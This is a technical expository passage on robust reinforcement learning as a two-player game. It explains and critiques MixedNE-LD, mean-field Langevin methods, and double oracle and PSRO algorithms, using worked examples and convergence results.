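The quantity $\epsilon^2$ acts as a temperature. At $\epsilon = 1$, a controller whose expected return is 1 lower than another's is 2.7 times less likely. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, a controller whose expected return is only 0.001 lower is about 22,000 times less likely, so nearly all the probability lies very close to the best controller. The steps may take an extremely long time to reach this distribution if they have to cross a region of low return.

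Following mirror descent faithfully would require samples of the opponent from every past round, because the Gibbs distribution depends on all of them. The total computation would grow with the square of the number of rounds. Hsieh and colleagues therefore replace each distribution with a running mean of its samples, and each player's gradient uses only the opponent's current mean. They present the averaging as a heuristic, supported by earlier successes in training single networks.

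These shortcuts remove much of what made the original algorithm work, because the controller no longer trains against past adversaries or against several current ones. The mean of a mixed strategy can also represent it poorly. For example, an even mixture of a north wind (+1) and a south wind (−1) has a mean of 0, so a controller trained against the mean trains in still air and learns nothing about either wind. The convergence proof does not cover the simplified algorithm.

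Hsieh and colleagues tested the simplified version on three artificial data sets, handwritten digits and photographs of bedrooms. They compared it with two standard optimisers, RMSProp and Adam. After 100,000 iterations on the bedrooms, it produced better-looking images than RMSProp, and Adam's images had degenerated into noise. They judged image quality by eye, citing doubts about the usual numerical scores.

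### The MixedNE-LD algorithm

Kamalaruban and colleagues use the simplified algorithm almost unchanged. It starts with one random controller $\theta_1$ and one random adversary $\omega_1$. Each outer iteration $t$ then works as follows:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta_t$ and $\omega_t$. The copies are the starting points both for the samples and for their running means, $\bar\theta$ and $\bar\omega$.
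2. Move the controller's sample by one noisy gradient step against the fixed adversary $\omega_t$:
$$\theta^{(k+1)} = \theta^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla_\theta h(\theta^{(k)}, \omega_t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi$$
3. Move the adversary's sample by one noisy step in the opposite direction, against the fixed controller $\theta_t$:
$$\omega^{(k+1)} = \omega^{(k)} - \eta\,\nabla_\omega h(\theta_t, \omega^{(k)}) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi'$$
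4. Update the running means: $\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\bar\theta + \beta\,\theta^{(k+1)}$, and likewise for $\bar\omega$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the samples have taken $K_t$ steps.
6. Move both players towards their means: $\theta_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,\theta_t + \beta\,\bar\theta$, and likewise for $\omega_{t+1}$.

When training ends, the algorithm returns the last pair, $\theta_T$ and $\omega_T$.

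The step size $\eta$ determines how far each gradient moves the weights, and the noise level $\epsilon$ determines how widely the samples spread. More inner steps $K_t$ give the samples more time to adapt to the fixed opponent. The damping factor $\beta$ controls how much of the old weights is kept. In the robot experiments $\beta$ is 0.9, so the running mean is close to the latest sample, which has a weight of 90%, while the two samples before it have weights of 9% and 0.9%.

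With only one inner step, the algorithm becomes very simple. Substituting step 4 into step 6 gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \beta^2\left(\eta\,\nabla_\theta h(\theta_t,\omega_t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi\right)$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, this is 81% of an ordinary gradient step with noise added, taken by one controller against one adversary.

### A game that traps gradient methods

To argue that noise helps, Kamalaruban and colleagues study a game in which each player controls one number between −2 and 2:

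$$h(\theta, \omega) = \theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$$

At (0, 0) the return is 0 and neither player can change it alone, so this is a pure equilibrium. (They describe it as the only mixed equilibrium too, but the controller can also draw $\theta$ from any distribution with a mean of zero. The expected return is then proportional to $\omega^2$, and the adversary still does best with $\omega = 0$.)

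The gradients are also zero wherever $\theta\omega = 0.5$. These points are bad for the controller because, for a fixed $\omega$, the return is a U-shaped curve in $\theta$ with its minimum of −0.25 at $\theta\omega = 0.5$. A controller that climbed its own gradient against a fixed adversary would never stop at these points, but an adversary that adapts at the same time can keep it there.

With infinitely small steps, the two players follow the gradient flow

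$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \omega\,(2\theta\omega - 1), \qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt} = -\theta\,(2\theta\omega - 1)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $\omega$ and adding them gives zero, so $\theta^2 + \omega^2$ is constant. From the starting point (1, 1.5), where it equals 3.25, the players move along a circle until they reach (1.78, 0.28) and stop, because $\theta\omega$ is 0.5 there. The controller gets −0.25, although it could get about 0.88 against the same adversary by switching to $\theta = -2$.

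Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the flow gets trapped in this way whenever $\theta\omega$ starts above 0.5. Even if the players rescale their gradients by the exact second derivatives, they can't reach the equilibrium, because $\theta\omega$ then stays constant.

They also claim that the flow converges to the equilibrium from other starting points. This is wrong, because the flow's distance from the origin stays constant. If that distance is at least 1, the players stop on the curve $\theta\omega = 0.5$, even if $\theta\omega$ started below 0.5. For example, players starting at (1.5, 0.1) stop at about (1.46, 0.34). If the distance is less than 1, they circle the equilibrium forever. Extra-gradient steps of finite size can still spiral inwards from points near the origin, because the game resembles $-\theta\omega$ there.

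The proof that noise helps starts at a trapped point and follows the players for two noisy steps. It shows that the expected product falls by

$$4\eta^2\left(\eta\,(\theta_1^2+\omega_1^2) + 14\eta^2\right)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and the players at (1.78, 0.28), the fall is about 0.019. This is small compared with the randomness, because the product has a standard deviation of about 0.83 after the first step alone.

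The lower product does not establish progress towards the equilibrium, although Kamalaruban and colleagues interpret it that way. The product is zero at (2, 0), for instance, which is not the equilibrium. Over the same two steps, the noise raises the expected squared distance from the origin from 3.25 to more than 4. In the simpler game $\theta\omega$, noise also adds $4\eta\epsilon^2$ to the expected squared distance at each simultaneous step, on top of the outward spiral that occurs without noise.

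The proof also covers a different algorithm from the one used in the experiments on this game. The algorithm in the proof has a noise level of $\epsilon = 1$, a single inner step and no averaging, while the experiments use $\epsilon = 0.01$, 50 inner steps and $\beta = 0.5$. Repeating the calculation with $\epsilon = 0.01$ gives a fall of only 0.0000013.

Their plots nevertheless show MixedNE-LD escaping from the trap after spending some iterations near it. Some noise appears to be necessary, because without it the same settings take the players from (1, 1.5) to the corner (2, 0.25), where the product is again 0.5. Even after escaping, the players may not settle at the equilibrium. Without noise, one outer iteration takes them from (0.1, 0.1) to about (−0.15, 0.33), more than twice as far from the origin. During the 50 inner steps each player reacts to a fixed opponent, so both overshoot,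 much as they do when they alternate best responses.

Kamalaruban and colleagues connect the example to neural networks by treating each pair of weights as a separate game of this kind. Gradient methods would then have to start close to the equilibrium in every pair, which becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of pairs grows. In a real network the weights interact, so this is at best a loose model. They also predict that MixedNE-LD will do slightly worse than gradient methods in games without such traps, because the noise then has no benefit.

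### Tests on simulated robots

The main experiments use the blended action-noise game with the adversary's share set to 0.1. They cover eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the walker, hopper, half-cheetah, ant, swimmer, humanoid, a reaching arm and an inverted pendulum. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained each controller for 0.5 million simulated steps and used five random seeds.

They built the method into deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the future return of each action. Each update changes the controller's weights to raise this estimate and the adversary's weights to lower it. They compared MixedNE-LD with two versions that add no noise to the weights. One alternates between the players, as Tessler and colleagues had done, and the other uses Extra-Adam, which combines extra-gradient steps with the Adam optimiser.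 All the policies are deterministic networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

After training, they removed the adversary and changed the robot's mass or the friction. They report that MixedNE-LD was more robust than both baselines, including on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' method had failed. In other tests, they changed two conditions at once, such as mass and the probability of disturbed actions. The paper plots the returns as curves and heat maps but gives no table of values, so it is hard to tell how large the gains are or to compare them with RAP's.

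They repeated the tests with TD3, an improved version of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. This time the adversary's share was 0, 0.1 or 0.2. MixedNE-LD with TD3 also did better than soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm without an adversary, on every task except the walker. In a toy problem with a one-dimensional state, it beat both baselines when the chance of a random action changed after training. But the settings chosen for that problem used the lowest available noise level and a single inner step.

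The tuning favoured MixedNE-LD. With DDPG, all three methods were tuned over six levels of exploration noise, which disturbs the actions during training. MixedNE-LD was also tuned over four levels of noise on the weights, so it had 24 possible settings, compared with six for each baseline. If all settings were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best of 24 would score on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six 1.3. This could exaggerate the reported gains if the same runs were used to choose the settings and to compare the methods, which the paper doesn't specify.

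The chosen noise levels also vary widely. The best initial level with DDPG was 0.01 on the half-cheetah and 0.00001 on the swimmer, while with TD3 it was 0.00001 on the half-cheetah. If gradients are typically of size 1, noise at the lowest level moves a weight about 700 times less per step than the gradient does, so the noise may hardly matter on tasks where that level was chosen.

The method also does little sampling in the sense of the theory. During training, the noise shrinks while the number of inner steps grows:

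| Outer iteration | Inner steps | Noise compared with its initial level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 70,000 | 2 | 3% |
| 161,000 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 271,000 | 15 | 0.0001% |

Early in training, when the noise is substantial, MixedNE-LD takes only one inner step per iteration, so it is gradient ascent and descent with noise. By the time it takes 15 inner steps, there is almost no noise left to make the samples explore. The program also updates the critic at every inner step, so late in training the critic gets up to 15 times as many updates per iteration as in the baselines. Better return estimates from these extra updates might account for some of the gain.

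### Noise without an adversary

MixedNE-LD returns one controller and one adversary, each a single set of weights. The paper's test turns off the exploration noise, so the robot runs one deterministic policy. The algorithm therefore can't produce a randomised controller even when the game requires one, as in Tessler and colleagues' one-state example. An engineer could save several controllers during training and draw one for each episode, but the experiments don't test this.

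During training, the noise slightly changes the single adversary's weights at each step, which gives some variety, but nothing ensures that the controller keeps training against a north wind while the adversary is producing a south wind. If MixedNE-LD does make controllers more robust, mixed strategies may have little to do with it.

A variant without an adversary supports this suspicion. Kamalaruban and colleagues set the adversary's share to zero and the number of inner steps to one, which leaves ordinary DDPG with noise on the controller's weights. They report that it improved on the baselines both with and without an adversary and performed nearly as well as the full method. They recommend it in practice because it needs much less computation. Since this version updates the critic no more often than the baselines do, extra critic training cannot explain its gains.

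Noise on the weights could help by itself in at least two ways. It could improve exploration, because a controller with altered weights tries a consistently different way of moving, while noise on the actions only makes the robot shake. It could also steer training towards regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the return, an effect for which Kamalaruban and colleagues point to earlier work. A controller that tolerates small errors in its own weights might also tolerate small errors in the robot's mass, although none of their experiments tests this.

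The versions with and without an adversary differ in more than the adversary, which makes them hard to compare. The noise level was chosen separately for each version, and with DDPG it differs on four of the eight tasks. On the swimmer, it is 0.00001 with an adversary and 0.01 without one. The number of inner steps also differs. A better test would fix the noise level and the number of inner steps, then add noise to the controller only, to the adversary only, or to both. If noise on the controller alone produced the full gain, sampling adversaries would be unnecessary. A larger effect from noise on the adversary would favour the explanation that varied opponents produce the gain.

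### Many noisy particles

Keeping many samples at once represents a distribution more faithfully. *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2020) uses $n$ controllers and $n$ adversaries, called particles. Each controller follows the average of its gradients against all $n$ adversaries, plus its own noise, and each adversary does the same against all $n$ controllers, with the opposite objective. This resembles RAP with a population on both sides and noise added to the weights. In their analysis, particles without noise can collapse onto a point that is not an equilibrium, even in simple games.

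As the number of particles grows, their random differences average out and the two clouds follow predictable equations for the distributions $p$ and $q$. Mathematicians call this the mean-field limit. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that if the distributions settle down, they must settle at the unique pair that satisfies

$$p^*(\theta) \propto e^{\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim q^*}[h(\theta,\omega)]/\epsilon^2}, \qquad q^*(\omega) \propto e^{-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p^*}[h(\theta,\omega)]/\epsilon^2}$$

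This pair is an entropy-regularised equilibrium. Each player acts as if it received a bonus of $\epsilon^2$ times the entropy of its distribution over policies, which measures how spread out that distribution is. Every policy therefore has nonzero probability, and better policies are more likely.

The wind game shows the downside of this bonus. By symmetry, the adversary blows from each side half the time, so leaning earns 5 on average and bracing earns 6. The table gives the robot's strategy at different temperatures.

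| Temperature $\epsilon^2$ | Probability of bracing | Average return guaranteed in either wind | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 5.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 5.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 5.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 5.99 | 0.01 |

The bonus also selects a single equilibrium. The ordinary game allows any probability of a north wind from 0.4 to 0.6, while the regularised one allows only 0.5.

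Regularised equilibria are less sensitive to errors in the estimated returns. The robot's ordinary equilibrium strategy would be to brace every time if bracing earned 5.1, and never to brace if it earned 4.9. In the regularised equilibrium at a temperature of 1, the probability of bracing would only fall from 0.36 to 0.31. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) proves this kind of stability for an equilibrium that combines regularisation with risk aversion. In the paper's experiments on coordination tasks, this combination made learned policies more robust to unfamiliar partners. The guarantees assume finitely many actions and value estimates that are linear in known features, so they don't extend to neural controllers that choose continuous forces.

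A low temperature brings the regularised equilibrium close to an ordinary one but can make convergence very slow. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that, even for a single player, the speed can fall exponentially as $1/\epsilon^2$ grows. The accuracy they can guarantee also depends on the number of weights. A hopper controller with two layers of 64 neurons has about 5,000. If each weight ranges over an interval of length 1 and a change of 0.1 in the weights is small enough to ignore, their condition for coming within 1 unit of return of an equilibrium requires $1/\epsilon^2$ to exceed roughly 32,000. The condition is only sufficient, so a higher temperature might work in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

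They also propose a method in which each particle has a probability as well as a position. The probability grows when the particle does better than average and shrinks when it does worse, as in mirror descent. Particles can then have unequal probabilities, which the equal weighting in RAP rules out, and a distribution can concentrate on a few policies. They tested both of their methods on artificial games and used the one with probabilities to train mixtures of image generators.

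### When noisy training converges

The theorem about regularised equilibria says where the distributions end up if they settle, not that they do. Guillaume Wang and Lénaïc Chizat posed the missing part as an open problem in 2024. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, answered it with a game in which noisy training can cycle forever. With the controller maximising, the return in their game is

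$$h(\theta,\omega) = \alpha\,\theta\omega + \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{\theta^4}{12} - \frac{\omega^2}{2} + \frac{\omega^4}{12}$$

Without noise, this game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses between about +1.73 and −1.73 with equal probability, so mixing is useful. But if $\alpha$ is large, the noise is small, and the samples start close together near the cycle, they stay close together. Each player's distribution then behaves like a single policy, and the averages of the controllers and of the adversaries keep circling the origin at a distance of about 2.

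They also simulated 500 particles with $\alpha = 1.5$. At a temperature of 0.25, the averages kept cycling. At 0.5, the particles spread into four clusters and settled, apparently at the regularised equilibrium. More noise can therefore stop the cycling, but it also moves the equilibrium further from that of the original game.

Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent–ascent and associated particle system*, prove that both distributions converge exponentially fast to the regularised equilibrium if they start close enough to it. The return can be any function with continuous second derivatives, but the strategies must lie on a torus, which means that each weight wraps around like an angle. The paper also shows that the cycling example can be adapted to a torus, so convergence from every starting point can't be guaranteed in general.

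For a finite number $n$ of particles, Seo and colleagues prove that the clouds approach the equilibrium to within some error, then stay about that close for a time that grows exponentially with $n$. The error shrinks as $n$ grows, but extremely slowly in high dimensions, because halving the distance between a cloud of points and a smooth distribution in $d$ dimensions takes about $2^d$ times as many points. A controller with 5,000 weights would need far too many particles if the whole distribution had to be right. Its return may depend on far fewer than 5,000 directions in weight space, in which case a modest number of particles could be enough, but the theorem doesn't show this.

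Other results guarantee convergence from any starting point by changing the algorithm or restricting the game. Lu (2022), in *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games*, lets one player learn much faster than the other. According to Seo and colleagues, the proof also needs a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition under which Langevin sampling quickly reaches its target distribution. They cite related guarantees for a fast player that always plays its regularised best response, and for methods by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which the players follow gradients averaged over time. Averaging retains some of the history that MixedNE-LD discards. It is less clear whether unequal speeds would help a robot, since Tessler and colleagues found that extra updates for the adversary worsened performance.

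*On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) keeps the original dynamics and proves exponential convergence when the return is strongly concave in the controller and strongly convex in the adversary. It also covers finite particle counts and step sizes, both of which leave some error. But mixed strategies are least necessary in these games because they already have a pure equilibrium.

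None of these theorems applies to the robot experiments with MixedNE-LD. The theory keeps the noise constant or lowers it on a schedule chosen for the proof, and its guarantees concern whole distributions or large numbers of particles. The experiments use one particle per player, and their noise nearly disappears during training. The theory also uses gradients of the true return, while DDPG estimates them with a critic that is still learning and can be biased. Finally, MixedNE-LD rescales the gradient step separately for each weight, which the basic theory doesn't cover.

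A test closer to the theory would train perhaps ten controllers against ten adversaries with constant noise, and score the set of controllers by drawing one for each episode. Running all 100 pairings would take a lot of compute, but each controller could face a few randomly chosen adversaries per update. The test could also measure how far apart the particles stay. If they bunched together as in Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien's game, the ten adversaries would give the controller little more variety than one.

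## Building a population by adding best responses

RAP and ROLAH require the designer to choose the number of adversaries in advance, and RAP gives them all equal weight. The double oracle method avoids both restrictions. Each side starts with one policy and repeatedly adds a best response to the other side's current mixture. After each addition, the method recalculates the weight of every policy.

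An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response, and the double oracle method has one for each side. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the method for a robot that has to cross a room without being seen. Before the robot sets off, the adversary places a sensor that the robot can't detect, and the robot is penalized whenever it is in view. A full payoff table would need a row for every possible path, but given the probability of each sensor position, a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the best path. The method therefore replaces one enormous table with a series of small tables and shortest-path problems.

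### One round of the method

The payoff table of the policies found so far is the restricted game. If the controller's policies are $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ and the adversary's are $\omega_1, \omega_2, \dots$, a round works as follows:

1. Solve the restricted game. The controller's weights $p_i$ are the solution of a linear program:
$$\max_{p,\,v}\ v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i\, h(\theta_i,\omega_j) \ge v \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i p_i = 1$$
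The adversary's weights $q_j$ solve the matching minimisation.
2. Find each side's best response to the other side's mixture, searching all policies and not only those in the table.
3. Compute the returns that these best responses produce:
$$u = \max_{\theta} \sum_j q_j\, h(\theta,\omega_j), \qquad \ell = \min_{\omega} \sum_i p_i\, h(\theta_i,\omega)$$
4. If the gap $u - \ell$ is small enough, stop. Otherwise add both best responses to the table and start the next round.

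The value of the full game lies between $\ell$ and $u$, as with the two bounds in fictitious play. The gap $u - \ell$ is the sum of the two sides' exploitabilities, so a gap of zero means both mixtures are equilibrium strategies.

Here is the method on the wind game, starting from "lean north" against a north wind.

| Round | Controller's policies | Adversary's policies | Value of restricted game | $\ell$ | $u$ | Gap |
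|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lean north | North | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Lean north | North, south | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Lean north, lean south | North, south | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | Lean north, lean south, brace | North, south | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In round 1, the adversary's best response is a south wind, which knocks the robot over. In round 2, the adversary always plays the south wind, so the controller adds "lean south". Each side then mixes its two policies equally. Against an even mixture of winds, bracing earns 6 and leaning earns 5, so the controller adds bracing. In round 4, neither side can improve, and the method stops at the value of the game. Fictitious play still had a gap of 0.58 after 100 rounds, and alternating best responses never produced bracing.

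McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a map of a university hall. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the method took 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the whole game as one linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the solver ran short of memory. Each side adds at most one policy per round, so the method used at most about a third of the sensor placements and a tiny fraction of the paths.

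They also point out that the average cost is the same whether the adversary draws one sensor position for the whole run or a new one at every step. A sensor only adds a cost to the places it can see, and the average of a sum of costs doesn't depend on how the draws at different steps are related. The result does not carry over to disturbance games, because a disturbance such as wind also changes where the robot goes next.

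### From double oracle to PSRO

A shortest-path algorithm can't compute exact best responses for a robot with continuous motors. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses reinforcement learning instead. To train a new controller, the program samples one stored adversary per episode according to the current mixture weights and keeps that adversary's network fixed. It trains a new adversary against the stored controllers in the same way.

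Unlike the double oracle method, PSRO also estimates the payoff table by running the policies against each other in the simulator, and it can use any rule to turn the table into weights. Lanctot and colleagues call such a rule a meta-strategy solver. If the solver returns an equilibrium of the restricted game, PSRO is the double oracle method with learned best responses. Equal weights make it a form of fictitious play.

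Training a controller this way resembles RAP, except that the adversaries are frozen and their weights can differ. A north wind therefore stays a north wind even if a south wind would currently do more damage. An uneven population also does no harm, because the solver can still give each direction half the weight if the table contains two copies of the north wind and one of the south.

Building a population this way takes a lot of simulation. Ten policies on each side need a table of 100 entries. If the program estimates each entry from 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, the table takes 10 million steps. Producing the policies takes twenty training runs, or eighteen if the first pair is untrained. If each run took 70 million steps, as one of the RAP experiments did, twenty runs would take about 1.4 billion steps. An eleventh policy on each side would add 21 table entries and two more training runs.

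Much of this training is repetitive, because every new controller has to learn basic skills again before it can learn to handle the latest adversary. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also describe a parallel version called deep cognitive hierarchies. The designer fixes the number of levels in advance, and a separate process trains each policy against the policies at its own level and below. The processes run simultaneously and periodically load the latest copies of each other's networks. These copies are slightly out of date, so the method only approximates PSRO. It also estimates the weights during training instead of storing a payoff table. This saves memory when there are many players, but with two players both versions need memory that grows with the square of the number of policies.

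Pipeline PSRO is a later, parallel version of PSRO. According to the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, it trains policies at several levels at once, each against an equilibrium mixture of the levels below it. A policy has therefore already learned the basic skills by the time the levels below it are finished. NeuPL also avoids relearning these skills, by representing all the policies with one network. An extra input selects the policy, so what the network learns about walking for one policy helps the rest.

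In tests on Leduc poker, a game with six cards, PSRO and its parallel version initially improved faster than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but their exploitability levelled off and fictitious play eventually did better. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to PSRO drawing a whole policy at the start of a game, while their version of fictitious play trains a single network that can randomise differently in each situation. Drawing one policy per episode helps to keep a wind steady, but it is a drawback in Leduc poker.

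### When the method converges

In a game with finitely many policies, the double oracle method must reach an equilibrium. Each round either ends the method or adds at least one new policy. If the method adds every policy, the restricted game is the full game. If it stops earlier, neither side has a better response in the full game, so the current mixtures are an equilibrium of that game.

*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extends the proof to games that have infinitely many policies and meet the conditions of Glicksberg's theorem. In these games, the gap falls below any positive target after a finite number of rounds, but the proof puts no upper limit on that number. The proof also requires exact best responses, which can be computed in the paper's small test games but which reinforcement learning can't guarantee.

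Approximate best responses can be good enough in a finite game. Bighashdel and colleagues state that PSRO with equilibrium weights still converges if, whenever a better response exists, training has some chance of finding one. But a failed search can make the method stop too early. If each learned response falls short of the true best response by at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{true gap} \ \le\ \text{measured gap} + 2\delta$$

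because both $u$ and $\ell$ may be off by $\delta$. A measured gap of zero would then show only that neither side can gain more than $2\delta$. In robot training, $\delta$ is unknown. The survey mentions a suitably modest name for such a result, a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning that the available computation did not find an improvement.

### How many policies the worst case requires

The method sometimes has to add every policy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three. In *Self-Play PSRO*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a larger example with six policies in a ring, where each policy beats the one before it and loses to the one after it. Three policies are enough here, because an equal mixture of every second policy is also an equilibrium, so they are not quite right to claim that any method that adds only pure best responses must add all six.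 The claim would hold for a ring of five or seven. Still, if both sides start from the same policy, the double oracle method finds the others in order around the ring and can't stop before it has five.

A small equilibrium doesn't guarantee quick convergence either. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) studies a game in which each player picks a whole number up to some limit. The player with the larger number scores 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players pick the largest number allowed. But the best response to a number is the next one up, because anything higher earns half as much, so the method moves up one number at a time.

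If the players choose the number one binary digit at a time, the rules are compact. Twenty digits give about a million numbers, and from random starting points the method needs at least 350,000 rounds on average. A designer therefore can't assume that PSRO will be quick just because one deterministic controller is enough. But Zhang and Sandholm report that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds usually produce strong play, even in very large games.

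Accepting an approximate equilibrium also reduces the number of rounds needed in some games. In another of their examples, one player picks a string of binary digits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium needs an exponential number of policies, but getting within $\epsilon$ of one takes only a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon$. In the game of picking the larger number, however, even a rough approximation takes exponentially many rounds.

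Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that a cleverer choice of weights can't prevent such cases if the solver uses only payoffs from the restricted table. For any such solver and any number of policies $N$, they construct a game in which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all $N$ policies first. They also prove that the method could solve the same kind of game in a few rounds with other weights, but choosing those weights requires payoffs from outside the table.

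### Why exploitability can rise

The gap never rose in the wind game, but it can. The continuous game that Adam and colleagues used in their first experiment shows why. The controller picks a number $x$ and the adversary a number $y$, both between −1 and 1, and the return is

$$5xy - 2x^2 - 2xy^2 - y$$

In equilibrium the controller plays $x = 0.2$, and the adversary plays 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22. The value is −0.48. This table shows the method's steps starting from $x = 0$ and $y = 0$.

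| Round | Controller's mixture | Adversary's mixture | $\ell$ | $u$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0 (56%), 0.75 (44%) | 0 (50%), 1 (50%) | −1.83 | −0.22 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0 (47%), 0.375 (53%) | 1 (78%), −1 (22%) | −0.55 | −0.48 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.1875 (93%), 0.375 (7%) | 1 (81%), −1 (19%) | −0.48 | −0.47 | 0.02 |

In round 3, the controller's exploitability jumps from 0.52 to 1.35. The restricted game contains only the adversary's policies 0 and 1, so the solver gives $x = 0.75$ almost half the weight. But $y = -1$, which the adversary has not yet found, reduces the return of $x = 0.75$ to about −5.4. Once the adversary adds $y = -1$, the gap falls quickly.

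This matters in practice because robot training rarely runs until the gap closes. An engineer who stopped after round 3 would have a more exploitable mixture than the one they started with, despite having trained more policies.

McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, propose a remedy that changes only how the program sets the weights. It chooses the controller's weights against every possible adversary instead of only those in the table. If $C$ is the set of controllers found so far, the weights solve

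$$\max_{p \text{ on } C}\ \min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[h(\theta,\omega)\right]$$

The adversary's weights solve the corresponding problem against every possible controller. With the two controllers from round 3, the anytime rule would give 73% of the weight to $x = 0$ and 27% to $x = 0.75$. This mixture would guarantee −0.70 instead of −1.83, and is also better than $x = 0$ alone, which guarantees −1.

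The guarantee can't get worse because the set $C$ only grows, and the best mixture from a larger set is at least as good as the best mixture from a smaller one. In a three-policy example from the paper, exploitability per player rises from 1 to 2 under the ordinary method but falls to 2/3 under the anytime rule.

Computing the weights exactly would mean solving a game in which one side can use any policy, which is infeasible for neural networks. Anytime PSRO therefore trains one adversary continuously against the controller's current mixture, while shifting the weights towards the controllers that do better against that adversary. The proof no longer applies, because the adversary may lag behind the true best response. In experiments on Leduc poker and random payoff tables, McAleer and colleagues report much lower exploitability than with the ordinary method.

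Using these weights for training as well may be unnecessary. Bighashdel and colleagues report an argument by Yongzhao Wang and others that the best mixture of the stored policies can't get worse under any version of PSRO, because every version only adds policies. An engineer could therefore grow the population with any solver and compute the safest weights at the end. The anytime rule solves the problem of stopping early, but that doesn't show that it finds better new policies.

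### Choosing which policies to add

The wind game shows that the two problems are separate, since equal weights can speed up the search for a new policy but give a poor final mixture. Suppose the solver gives all stored policies equal weight. Once the adversary has both winds, the controller trains against an even mixture of them and adds bracing one round earlier than it would with equilibrium weights. Its population is then "lean north" and "brace". An equal mixture of these guarantees only 3, while putting all the weight on bracing guarantees 6. Bighashdel and colleagues accordingly describe work that compares populations by their least exploitable mixture, whatever solver produced them.

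Lanctot and colleagues were concerned that a policy trained against an exact equilibrium would never meet the opponents that have zero weight in it, so they gave each of the $K+1$ stored policies a probability of at least $\gamma/(K+1)$. On Leduc poker, $\gamma = 0.4$ gave the lowest exploitability of the values they tried. With ten stored policies, that means each has at least a 4% chance of being drawn. A smaller value, $\gamma = 0.1$, worked best for beating particular weak opponents.

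In Self-Play PSRO, each side adds a stochastic policy along with the usual best response. To produce it, the method trains a second policy against the opponent's current best response and averages that policy over the whole training period. Because the average is stochastic, it can replace several deterministic policies. Both policies learn from the same simulated games, so the second requires extra computation but no extra simulation. McAleer and colleagues report that Self-Play PSRO outperformed both ordinary and Anytime PSRO on Leduc poker, and that the gap was large from the first iteration onward.

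Other variants reward a new policy for being different from the existing ones. In their survey, Bighashdel and colleagues divide the measures of difference into behavioural measures, which compare what policies do, such as the states they visit and the actions they take, and response measures, which compare the returns policies get against the stored opponents. Behavioural variety does not guarantee robustness, since two gaits could look very different and fail in the same wind. The survey also cites Yao and colleagues' criticism that many of these measures have no clear connection to how closely the population approximates an equilibrium. Their method, PSD-PSRO, uses a measure chosen to provide that connection.

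Global PSRO, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, tests several possible additions before choosing one. It scores a population by the exploitability of its best mixture, which they call population exploitability. For a set of controllers $C$ in a disturbance game, this would be

$$v^* - \max_{p \text{ on } C}\ \min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[h(\theta,\omega)\right]$$

The two controllers in round 3 above have a population exploitability of 0.22, even though the mixture chosen by the double oracle method has an exploitability of 1.35.

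Each round of Global PSRO has two phases. In the first, the program forms several mixtures of the stored policies, one from an ordinary solver and the others at random. It then trains a single network, which takes the mixture as an input, to respond to each one. In the second phase, the program tries adding each response to the population in turn and estimates the resulting population exploitability, much as Anytime PSRO does. It keeps the response with the lowest estimate, along with the best response that it trained to make that estimate. It also adjusts the estimates to penalise responses that get almost no weight in the new mixture, because their low estimates may be due to noise.

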